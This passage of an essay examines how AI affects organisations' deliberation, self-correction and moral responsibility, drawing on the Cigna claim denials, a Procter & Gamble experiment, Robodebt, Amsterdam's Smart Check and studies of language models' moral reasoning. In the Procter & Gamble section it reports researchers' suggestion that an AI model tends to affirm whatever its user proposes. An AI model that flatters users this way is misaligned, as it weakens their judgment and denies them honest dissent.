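Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures and doesn't deny anyone care, because it checks claims after treatment. Cigna has also described PxDx as simple sorting technology, which seems fair, since a list of accepted pairs is a fixed rule and not a learned model. But a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay for the test, and a doctor can sign a denial without reviewing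 the claim, whatever kind of software flagged it.

Patients brought a proposed class action against Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, finding it plausible that Cigna had broken the terms of plans under which a medical director decides what is medically necessary. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors worked.

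If the reports are accurate, Cigna's routine treated a mismatch with the list as enough to deny a claim, and the doctors' role was to make each denial look like a medical judgment. A doctor who opened the files might have noticed that some patients had good reasons for an unlisted test, and several doctors who compared notes might have noticed that the list was wrong. Such discussion affects whether an organisation can learn from its mistakes. It is similarly unclear what approval adds when military officers approve targets within seconds.

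### A model as colleague or mediator

Companies often put people from different departments on the same team because each notices things the others miss. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested whether AI can contribute what such a colleague does. At the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, 791 employees each spent a day between May and July 2024 developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a GPT-4 assistant. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then rated the solutions without knowing who had produced them or how.

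| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Baseline | +0.37 |
| Two people | +0.24 | +0.39 |

The figures show average quality, in standard deviations above the average for people who worked alone without AI. One person with the assistant did about as well as two people without it. The assistant also supplied some of the missing perspective. Without it, researchers working alone proposed technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but with it the two groups' proposals became hard to tell apart. Solutions from pairs without AI clustered at either the technical or the commercial end, probably because one member had dominated, while those from pairs with AI were spread more evenly.

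The assistant did not help people judge what they had produced. Participants came up with five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, while people and pairs with AI picked theirs about 37% of the time. Random choice would have picked it 20% of the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that an assistant tends to affirm whatever its user proposes, whereas a coworker introduces friction and dissent. People may also have a weaker grasp of ideas they developed with AI, since many participants kept more than three-quarters of the assistant's sentences in their final text.

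Procter & Gamble staff who used AI still ended up with better solutions, because all their ideas were better to begin with, but they became somewhat worse at evaluating those ideas. The difference in how well they chose was modest, and a current model might raise objections more readily than GPT-4 did. It is also unclear how far the result extends from product ideas to decisions about what an organisation owes people. Still, evaluation is the part of deliberation that matters most when a proposal looks good but is wrong.

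A model can also mediate between the members of a group. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in the journal *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. Members then criticised the leading statement, and the system produced a revised version.

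In experiments with several thousand people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. The revised statements took account of minority objections. But the human mediators were ordinary participants, and professionals might have done better. Participants also never argued with each other directly, so they learned each other's reasons only through the statements. On the penalties panel, such a system might draw everyone's attention to C's loan agreement. It might also produce a tactful sentence about Marek's family finances that all three members could sign. Agreement, though easy to measure, does not show that the members have understood each other's reasons.

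### The charge that AI destroys institutions

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. They define an institution as the shared norms and practices of a field, which organisations such as courts and newspapers put into effect. They hold that organisations think, unlike institutions, so their argument applies to group agents as well. They claim that AI, when used as its designers intended, erodes expertise, short-circuits decision-making and isolates people from each other.

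Hartzog and Silbey accept that Schmitz and Bryson's conditions for using AI in a bureaucracy could work in theory. In practice, they argue, people under pressure to save time and money will neglect the safeguards, and resisting the temptation to do so everywhere and indefinitely would take superhuman willpower.

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. For each of their charges, he asks what AI is being compared with. In his abstract, which Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints, he objects that they compare AI with institutions as they ought to work. He argues that real institutions often fall well short of that ideal and that AI might sometimes repair their failings. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, reports that Perlman recommends "calibration" over "paralysis"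 and drafted the reply with Claude's help. Horwitz himself adds that commitment to roles and rules was already weakening before AI arrived, so AI may be speeding up a decline that it did not start.

On expertise, Hartzog and Silbey argue that an organisation loses whether the AI system is right or wrong. If it is usually right, employees stop practising their skills and passing them on to colleagues. If it is wrong, someone has to find and fix the mistake. Perlman asks whether expert help was available in the first place, because for someone who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect AI assistance is often no assistance.

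The Procter & Gamble experiment gives him some support. Employees who rarely worked on new products did about as well alone with AI as pairs that included someone with regular experience. But they had the AI's help for only a day, and the experiment did not test whether they could do the work without it afterwards. The recruiters put in less effort with the better system, which might weaken their skills over the years but is not itself a loss of skill. These studies therefore do not settle the charge.

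The second charge, about decision-making, has much more evidence behind it. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI removes the points at which people would stop to reflect or object, and hides the rules it applies. In their example, which resembles the Cigna case, software selects which medical bills an insurer will pay, and the patient learns only that the cost has gone up. They also argue that software cannot show moral courage because it has nothing to lose, and contrast it with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 refused to pass on a warning of American missiles that turned out to be a system error.

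The Cigna reports, the recruiters' shorter reading times, two of the three radiology departments and the pairs who chose better without AI all fit this charge. Perlman's question still has some force, because hidden-profile research shows that human groups often fail to share what they know, and a busy doctor could sign a denial unread long before PxDx. But with software, a company's doctors can do this hundreds of thousands of times in two months. The evidence does not support Hartzog and Silbey's stronger claim that the damage is inevitable. The lung cancer radiologists kept weighing the machine's findings against their own, although this took considerable extra time.

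Horwitz thinks the third charge, isolation, is probably the hardest to dispute. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI displaces contact between colleagues and flatters its users, who then lose practice in dealing with people who disagree. They cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. Of those who had received it, 42% thought the colleague who sent it was less trustworthy, and half thought they were less capable. Perlman would presumably want to compare this with how well those colleagues got on before.

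The experiments support this charge least. Procter & Gamble's staff reported more enthusiasm and less frustration when they worked with AI, and the Habermas Machine's groups ended up less divided. Neither finding is much evidence about colleagues who work together for years, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues warn that some friction is useful. AI could more plausibly isolate people by reducing staff. If one person with AI matches a pair, an employer has an obvious reason to stop paying for the second person. Pairs with AI produced a solution in the top tenth about 15% of the time, compared with about 6% for people working alone without it, which is a reason to keep both. But that matters mainly to employers looking for exceptional ideas, and a housing office processing claims isn't looking for them. It might replace its three-member panel with one official and a model and make fewer mistakes on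 average, but C would no longer be there to produce Marek's loan agreement if the model overlooked it.

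## Self-correction: whether the organisation can find and repair its own mistakes

If a model overlooks Marek's loan agreement and nobody notices, the housing office will wrongly penalise him, and it will probably do the same to other people who borrow from relatives. Whether the mistake lasts a week or ten years depends on the office's capacity for self-correction, which some writers call institutional learning. It takes four steps, which Ana's refused rent supplement can illustrate:

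1. Detect the error: someone notices that the office is refusing people whose income rose for only one month.
2. Trace its cause: someone works out that the three-month average is to blame, and not a typing mistake.
3. Change the procedure: someone with the authority to do so lets caseworkers leave out one-off payments.
4. Check the change: some months later, someone looks at new decisions to see whether the wrongful refusals have stopped and whether the new rule has caused others.

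An office can correct many mistakes without changing the procedure that causes them. Suppose the averaging rule wrongly refuses 40 people a month, ten of them object, and a reviewer pays all ten. The other 30 get nothing, and next month the rule refuses another 40. In *Organizational Learning* (1978), Chris Argyris and Donald Schön called this single-loop learning, in which people correct a result without questioning the policy or goal behind it. In double-loop learning, they revise the policy or goal as well. Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat, which keeps a room at a set temperature but has no way to assess whether that temperature is right.

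Organisations need both kinds, since Ana should not have to wait for her money while the office rethinks its rules. *Organizational learning for intelligence amplification adoption*, a case study of software that helps doctors decide when to give antibiotics to premature babies, also includes both among the processes a hospital needs to adopt such a system well.

Software is good at correcting wrong outcomes. Once a reviewer has paid Ana, a program can search last year's refusals for similar cases and reopen them all in an afternoon. A current language model could also read the objections, spot the pattern and suggest a better rule. But the office learns from the suggestion only if someone there can judge whether it is right and has the power to adopt it.

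### How a state learns from a war

Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics, and Jenny Davis, a sociologist, argue that AI could weaken a state's ability to examine and reform itself, with the gravest consequences in decisions about going to war. They mean systems that predict what an adversary will do or interpret signs of aggression but leave the final decision to people. Officials would use these systems at many points and build them into ordinary routines, so a leader could not simply leave them out of a meeting as one might an adviser. Erskine and Davis call this "Borgs in the org", after the part-human, part-machine species in *Star Trek*. They fear it will lead to institutional atrophy, in which the state's ability to correct itself declines through disuse.

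On their account, institutional learning has two stages. The organisation first reflects on what it did and what followed, and commits to internal change. It then reforms its structure so that it will act differently even if its members' attitudes stay the same. A minister's private resolve to be more careful next time would not count, because it would be lost when the minister left office.

Their example is Britain after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 2009 the prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced a public inquiry chaired by John Chilcot. Seven years later it concluded that Britain had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful alternatives, and that Saddam Hussein had not posed an imminent threat. It also drew lessons for how ministers should make decisions together. In 2017 the government's national security adviser reported on the work that followed, which covered the flow of information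 and advice, the culture of the national security staff, and ways of adjusting a strategy when things go wrong.

Erskine and Davis do not present this as a perfect case. It was slow, since the inquiry reported 13 years after the invasion, and most of the evidence that anything changed comes from the government's own account. Their two stages also leave out checking whether the change worked, and an organisation that skips this check can rewrite its procedures and then repeat the error. But the inquiry does show what this kind of learning requires. Chilcot's team had to establish what ministers knew, how they interpreted it, and which alternatives they considered.

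### Four obstacles to learning

Erskine and Davis expect embedded AI to obstruct self-correction in four ways. They offer their argument as a starting point for research and have not measured the effect, so the case for each obstacle depends on their reasoning and on evidence from elsewhere.

Disruption is probably the most short-lived of these problems. New systems reroute information, which can break chains of command, lines of accountability and the reviews that followed them. Erskine and Davis accept that an organisation may rebuild these in time. Any large reorganisation causes the same trouble, and the remedy is to settle who answers for what before relying on the new system. The disruption would last only if an organisation kept replacing its systems before it had settled this.

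Opacity is a more serious problem. If a forecast helped to persuade a cabinet to go to war, and nobody can say how the system reached it, an inquiry cannot tell which part of the reasoning went wrong or what to reform. One reply is that AI leaves better records than meetings do, since minutes are brief, memories fade, and people who took part in a disastrous decision have reasons to misremember it. Erskine and Davis anticipate this reply, and argue that a stored output only appears to give access to the reasoning, because it records what the system concluded but not how.

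The reply is stronger than they allow. An investigator can rerun a system on an altered file, as the housing office could with Ana's, which is impossible with a cabinet's deliberations. Even simple logs can correct human testimony, as the time stamps in Michigan's MiDAS case did. But a rerun requires the organisation to have kept the exact input, the instructions, any documents the system retrieved and the version of the model, which a supplier may since have withdrawn. A rerun also cannot explain why ministers trusted the forecast. An inquiry would need to ask them, and would learn little if they had not thought about it.

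Automation bias may be the hardest obstacle to remove once it has spread through an organisation. Erskine and Davis describe two versions. In the weaker one, many individuals defer to AI outputs, and the effect compounds as reports move up the hierarchy. In the stronger one, deference becomes part of the procedure. Managers cut the time for checking a forecast, staff come to see the check as redundant, and eventually someone abolishes it. Even a sceptical official then has no occasion to object. If the reports about Cigna are accurate, its doctors worked under this kind of routine.

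An organisation can check for unnoticed errors with a modest amount of staff time. If a housing office decides 10,000 claims a year, it can ask officials to decide a random sample of 200 again without seeing the original results. If 2% of the original decisions were wrong, the chance that the sample would contain no wrong decision is 0.98²⁰⁰, or just under 2%. At 20 minutes a file, the review would take about 67 hours. The sample should be random because appeals reveal only the errors that people have the time and confidence to contest. In fraud detection, an office that investigates only the claimants its model flags never finds out whom the model missed.

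The remaining obstacle is conservatism. Organisations already resist change, and Erskine and Davis think machine learning will make them resist it more, because a model trained on past data projects past patterns onto the future. A course of action with no precedent may never appear among the options. In tests by Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed a somewhat similar tendency, but the largest Claude and GPT models showed no detectable sign of it.

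AI does, however, make changes easier to carry out. An office with 200 caseworkers may need a year to retrain them all in a new interpretation of "regular income", and some will quietly keep to the old one. With a language model, the office can change one paragraph of instructions and apply the new interpretation to every claim the next morning. Conservatism is therefore a danger mainly in detecting mistakes, because the office may have fewer people who would notice that a change is needed.

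### Why an organisation needs people who disagree with it

A simulation in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) gives a reason to worry about losing those people. March studied how organisations divide their efforts between exploring new possibilities and exploiting what they already know. Exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so organisations that learn from experience drift towards it and can become very good at a second-rate way of working.

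In the simulation, the world consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. For the housing office, one such fact might be whether overtime usually recurs. An organisation has 50 members, who begin with random beliefs about each fact or with none. It also has a code, March's word for the beliefs stored in its rules and procedures, which starts out blank. Two things then happen in every round:

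- Members learn from the code. Wherever a member's belief differs from a belief in the code, the member adopts the code's with probability p₁.
- The code learns from the members whose beliefs are more accurate overall than its own. If most of them disagree with it about some fact, it may switch to their view. The chance that it stays the same is (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where k is the number of these members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree.

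If p₂ is 0.5 and k is 3, for example, the code has a 12.5% chance of staying unchanged. Nobody in the simulation observes the world directly, so the code can improve only by copying members who happen to know better.

March varied the two learning rates and ran each combination 80 times. Members and code always ended up with the same beliefs, some of them false. Their beliefs were most accurate when the code learned quickly from members who learned slowly from it. Fast learners gain at first, because the code is more accurate than the average member. But the code can learn only from people who differ from it, and fast learners soon adopt its beliefs. For any given average speed, a mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group.

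March then let the world change, giving each fact a 2% chance of reversing in every round. With a fixed membership, the code's accuracy rose and then fell to chance, because once everyone agreed, their beliefs could no longer change. Accuracy did not collapse when each member had a 10% chance per round of being replaced by a newcomer. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some held correct beliefs that the code lacked.

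*Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu, 2022) extends this line of thought to AI. In its theoretical model, handing people's decisions to machine learning reduces the diversity of an organisation's routines, because a single statistical model replaces many people's slightly different ways of handling a case. It also reduces the knowledge that goes with a routine, such as what causes what, which circumstances matter, and what holds more generally. Balasubramanian and colleagues propose that both losses aggravate the myopia of learning, the tendency to favour what is near and familiar, though the size of the effect depends on the setting.

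The first loss fits March's simulation. An office that replaces 50 caseworkers with one model has in effect set p₁ to its maximum, since every decision follows the code from the first day. Nobody is left who does things differently and might turn out to be right. Balasubramanian (2024), in *In the News and Trending*, gives a hiring example. A firm can use a model to pick the best five of 100 applicants in seconds, but it may pass over an excellent candidate who does not resemble past successes. A human recruiter might have taken a chance on that person, and the firm would have learned from the result.

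Balasubramanian acknowledges that the theory did not cover generative AI. This omission matters most for the second loss. A model that predicts overpayments from a table of numbers has no information about why people work overtime, but a language model can produce a good account of the reasons and a question for Ana. Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, so generative AI may do less to preserve diversity.

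Simulations that include both human and machine learners also give more hopeful results than the theory does. In them, machine learning reduces the need for people to explore, and relying on it can help an organisation learn in a changing environment. That benefit requires a large investment in setting up the systems and coordinating them with people. Human adjustments to the systems are mostly useful but sometimes do harm.

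*Knowledge Activation* (2026) applies March's warning to AI agents that write software. Companies increasingly give these agents written instructions that set out the company's approved way to do a task. The paper accepts that a company with many such instructions may become ever more efficient at a poor practice. It replies that an agent uses its own general reasoning where no instructions exist, and that staff will keep adding new instructions from experience. The agent's general reasoning doesn't help much, because the problem arises in tasks that already have instructions, where the agent has no reason to try anything else. Additions from staff could help, as long as staff still do enough of the work to learn from it.

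Some of this research is encouraging for organisations with duties. March remarked in 1991 that computers often increase the reliability of decisions faster than their average quality. That can be a handicap for a firm with many rivals, because coming first takes an exceptional result. But a housing office owes each claimant a correct decision, so it should welcome reliability until changes in rents, jobs or the law make its decisions consistently wrong.

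### Loss of skill

Someone has to recognise when a model has become outdated, but using the model may erode people's ability to do so. In *Fading Memories*, Gerlach and Lange (2026) describe a cycle that can cause this. Machine learning models depend on past data, so they gradually stop matching the world (model drift) and need people to repair them. Between repairs, employees use the relevant skill less often. Some forget it, others leave, and new recruits never fully acquire it. The next repair is therefore worse, and the people doing it may have picked up the model's errors.

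*The AI knowledge trap*, the University of Passau's summary of the research, gives the example of factory quality control. To retrain a model that spots faulty parts, someone has to label new examples as faulty or sound, and the company may no longer employ anyone who can do this well. The theory combines existing research and presents no new data, so it explains how this loss of expertise could occur but not how often it does.

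Gerlach and Lange overrate older rule-based software when they treat it as a stable store of knowledge, in contrast to machine learning. A rule that excludes anyone earning €1,800 or more stays the same, so it becomes more wrong every year that wages and rents rise. Staff can also lose track of what stored rules mean, as they did with the Dutch benefit and tax systems.

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The study looked only at colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of those done before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of those done afterwards.

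The study was not randomised, so the later patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Patients were not necessarily worse off overall, since the AI may have found adenomas that doctors would have missed. But the doctors were experienced, and the comparison covered only a few months before and after the change. If skill can fade that quickly in specialists who still hold the instrument themselves, it could presumably fade at least as fast in officials who only approve recommendations.

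The housing office's random sample would help here too. Deciding 200 files a year without the model gives officials some practice and gives the office decisions to compare with the model's. But 200 files split among 20 people is only ten each, which is hardly enough to stay competent. The office would do better to give all the files to two or three people and accept that the rest will lose the skill.

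### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented case of a government automating a procedure and then failing for years to correct it. The scheme used simple rules rather than machine learning. It was meant to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, and it relied heavily on income averaging, according to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry.

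The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If it had nothing more precise, it divided the annual figure by 26. This was the error MiDAS made with quarterly wages, but over a whole year. Someone who earned A$26,000 by June and nothing afterwards would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The department then treated any benefits from the months without work as overpaid unless the person could show otherwise, which might mean finding payslips from five years before.

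Government lawyers identified the problem before the scheme began, according to *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers. In June 2014, a minute within the Department of Human Services described the scheme's main features and did not mention the law as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, took its own legal advice, and in November 2014 its lawyers warned that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this warning to Human Services at the time. When the government announced the scheme in its 2015 budget, one part of the state knew of a fatal flaw in what another part was building, much as Townsend Thoresen's managers knew about open bow doors and its captains did not.

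Later legal advice within the government was worse. The Royal Commission described an "extraordinary assumption" in that advice, in a passage of its report that the association Self-Employed Australia reproduces. The lawyers seem to have assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report a change in income, so they were treating the calculation's output as evidence that the calculation was right.

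Further warnings came from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard challenges to benefit decisions. Its first tier ruled against averaging in numerous cases. A well-functioning department would either have appealed to establish what the law was or stopped using the method. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the Commission's finding that the Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and kept averaging. Neither department appealed to the second tier, whose decisions were public, so the rulings stayed out of public view and the Department of Social Services avoided bad publicity.

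This was almost purely single-loop learning. People who took their cases to the tribunal could get their debts cancelled, but the rule kept producing the same kind of debt for everyone else.

The scheme also survived public scrutiny. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary for staff at Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme came under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that it outlasted several inquiries by oversight agencies. A Federal Court case ended it. In November 2019 the government conceded that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato by averaging was unlawful, and stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. The following year it promised to refund about A$721 million.

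Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Robodebt Royal Commission, which began in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote that officials had shown remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal, had rushed it, and had gone to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings. She also found dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of legal foundation. The Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The minister began the government's response, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, by quoting the verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

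Automation made the scale of the scheme possible. Before the scheme, staff reviewed about 20,000 cases a year and would often ask an employer for the actual pay dates. At its height, the system started about 20,000 reviews a week. Automation also removed many of the staff who might have seen from a file that the debt made no sense, and left the person who received the letter to disprove it.

Officials, however, chose the averaging rule, and they had used it in a pilot in which staff still did much of the work by hand. It was also people who withheld legal advice from another department, declined to appeal against embarrassing rulings and misled the public about the law. Without averaging, officials could have used the same software to match tax records and ask people about genuine discrepancies. But the software greatly increased the number of people affected, and officials would have issued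 unlawful debts to far fewer people if they had used averaging without it.

Erskine and Davis's technical worries don't explain the failure either. The rule was transparent enough that lawyers rejected it from a description and tribunal members explained what was wrong with it case by case. The government detected the error and traced its cause but did not change the procedure for nearly five years. Once the government decided to stop, the rule's simplicity helped, because it could identify the debts that rested on averaging and refund them together. If hundreds of caseworkers had each made their own mistakes, the government would have had to reopen every file.

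Those five years are good grounds for blaming the government as a group agent, because it had the information and the authority to act, and its procedures allowed it to avoid doing so. Several of the Commission's 57 recommendations are meant to prevent such avoidance. One is a system for alerting a department to tribunal decisions that raise important legal or policy issues.

The compensation has also increased in light of the Commission's findings. The people affected settled a class action in 2021 and received about A$112 million the following year, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Their lawyers appealed against that settlement in September 2024, relying on evidence that had emerged since. The government then agreed to pay another A$475 million, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reports that about 125,000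 people will share it, an average of A$3,800 each, and calls it the largest class action settlement in the country's history.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judge (Beach, 2026) called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration" and referred to ministerial incompetence. The new claims included misfeasance in public office, which depends on whether officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it. Because the parties settled, the court did not decide that question at trial.

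### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam did use machine learning, and corrected itself within months. Its model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation for possible fraud or error. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* described the model's history in a joint investigation in 2025.

The city tried hard to make the model fair. It chose a model whose workings people could inspect, left out characteristics such as nationality and gender, and tested for bias before using it. The tests showed that the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The developers reweighted the training data, which greatly reduced the gap in further tests.

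In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications over three months. The bias came back in a different form, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, although the city had hoped to investigate fewer, and was no better at finding applications with real problems. The city dropped it in November 2023.

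Amsterdam went through all four steps. It detected the first bias, traced it to the training data, changed the data and checked the result on real cases. Without the pilot, it would have relied on tests the model had passed. It could also compare the model with caseworkers because it still employed people who did the job without the model. That comparison would be hard to make five years after letting them go.

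The city had an easier task than the Australian government because it was ending a trial that involved few people. Australian ministers would have had to give up savings they had already announced and admit that they had taken money unlawfully. This suggests that the best time to test a delegated procedure is before anyone's budget or reputation depends on it. Later checks are still needed, because a model that does well in a three-month pilot may perform worse afterwards.

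Amsterdam examined the purpose behind the model less thoroughly. The city's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, had opposed Smart Check from early on and questioned whether the city should search applicants for signs of fraud in this way at all. A pilot that measures error rates cannot answer that double-loop question. When the city dropped the model, caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, with whatever biases they had before.

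## Moral understanding: whether humans must take part in each decision

Amsterdam could not have answered its Participation Council without understanding why checking welfare applicants for signs of fraud might wrong people who had done nothing suspicious. If only people can supply this kind of moral understanding, an organisation that hands its decisions to AI systems could lose it while its other capacities improve. The organisation might hold one consistent view, read every letter and correct its mistakes quickly, and still not be fit for blame.

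### Storrs-Fox's argument

The philosopher David Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* (2024), argues that this could happen to many organisations. He imagines a future Boeing in which AI engineers, managers and quality inspectors work alongside human ones. It would be a mixed group, a group agent in which both humans and AI systems fill decision-making roles. His argument has four premises:

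1. An agent is culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. A dog that dirties the carpet is annoying, but few people would call it guilty.
2. AI systems, at least those of today and the near future, have no such grasp.
3. A mixed group can have it through its human members. Boeing builds planes through its members, and in the same way it can recognise through them that it was wrong to cut corners, and then hire more experienced safety inspectors.
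4. A group is culpable for a particular action only if it could have brought its moral grasp to bear on that action.

Storrs-Fox concludes that a mixed group of humans and AI systems is culpable for what it does only if humans play an appropriate role in causing it. A company could employ thousands of decent people and still not be culpable for a disaster if none of them took part in the decision that caused it.

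Storrs-Fox left which roles humans must fill to a later post. In July 2025 he spoke on whether a mixed group can be blameworthy at a conference listed in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, and his web page lists a paper on group agency and AI as under review. So far, his argument implies that regulators should care where people are placed, but it doesn't specify which roles they should fill.

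An opinion article in the magazine Undark (2026) proposes giving every AI agent a named owner, or "human-of-record", and an "authority envelope", which sets out what the agent may do, to whom and with what data, and when it must stop or refer a matter upwards. This would at least prevent an organisation from claiming that nobody was in charge. But a person who nominally owns 500 agents may understand very little of what they do, so naming an owner doesn't ensure that anyone's moral understanding informs the decision.

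### Why not blame only the people?

Storrs-Fox uses Britain's infected blood scandal to argue against holding only a group's human members responsible, which would be the simplest policy if AI systems can't be guilty. The final report, published in May 2024, describes how the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products although the risk was known. Many people contributed, through bad licensing and procurement decisions, poor risk assessment and failures to investigate. Each may bear only a little of the blame, because they played a small part, were under pressure and understood little of what was happening. In his view, only the British state is fully culpable for the whole.

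This reply assumes that a bad event creates a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody must bear. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) rightly reject that assumption in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, and List similarly points out that a hurricane that does huge damage is not itself to blame. The infected blood case therefore shows why it would be useful to blame the state, but Storrs-Fox still needs his four premises to show that the state is a fit target for blame.

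Another proposal is to treat the human members of a mixed group as a group agent of their own and blame that agent. Storrs-Fox replies that in many cases no such agent exists. The left-handed employees of a company have no goals or actions of their own as left-handed employees, and they would not acquire any if AI systems replaced all their right-handed colleagues. This reply is convincing when the humans are scattered through a company, but less so when the company still has an all-human board, which has its own meetings, votes and minutes and is plausibly a group agent already. We could blame the board for what it authorised, though it may never have heard of the decision that did the harm.

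Blaming only people has another drawback if the blame falls on whoever happens to be working with the AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports experiments on joint failures, such as a lending team of one employee and one AI model that keeps rejecting qualified applicants from a protected group. Participants shifted responsibility onto the human, although one might expect them to blame the AI. The experiments measured whom people blame, not who deserves blame, but they suggest that an employee with little influence over a model could end up being held responsible for it.

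### Do language models understand right and wrong?

Of the four premises, new evidence could most easily overturn the claim that AI systems have no grasp of moral matters. Many people prefer the moral advice of current language models to a human's. Whether this shows understanding depends on the distinction between moral performance and moral competence, which researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities set out in *Nature* in 2026. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the paper, explained the distinction to his university's magazine, the UAB Reporter (2026). Performance requires only morally appropriate outputs, while competence also requires producing them for the reasons that make them appropriate.

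Good answers alone cannot distinguish the two, because a model may have learned both the standard dilemmas and the standard commentary on them from its training data. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the *Nature* paper calls this the facsimile problem. As a remedy, May describes writing cases that no model has seen and then varying the details. For example, lying to one's spouse becomes more acceptable if it is part of planning a surprise party, but not if it happens on a Tuesday. A housing office could test a model on Ana's claim in the same way. The model's answer should depend on why she worked overtime in June, but not on her surname.

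May does not believe current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the pessimists have overstated their case. They re-examined MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Models had scored only about 60 to 75% against those lists. But the philosophers had been asked to list what matters, while the models had been asked for an open-ended answer, which nobody would expect to mention every point. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked the models to list what matters too.

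| Model | Philosophers' points covered in the model's own list | Score for an open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models also raised points that the philosophers had left out, more than twice as many as the philosophers' points that the models missed. Nearly half of the models' additions concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these may not be moral considerations. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were narrower than the benchmark's instructions allowed. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' average score from 71% to 89%, although some rise was to be expected because the new criteria were easier to meet.

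The table's last row makes it harder to read the results as evidence of understanding. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, covered nearly as many of the philosophers' points as vastly more capable models did. One would expect this if the task mostly measures knowledge of what people usually say about dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar say that their results leave open whether models judge for the right sort of reasons, and that a model could still fail in messier settings where it has to work out for itself what matters.

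Organisations work in messier settings than the short moral stories usually used to test models. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), by Kilov and colleagues, including Lazar, found that models generally outperformed people without special training on such stories. But the stories come with the morally important features already picked out. The paper argues that these tests may therefore greatly overestimate models, because finding what matters among irrelevant details is a large part of moral skill. A claimant's file might contain forty pages of payslips and one sentence about a sister in hospital. Zhu and Lazar also cite work in which irrelevant emotional detail shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases that were not especially ambiguous.

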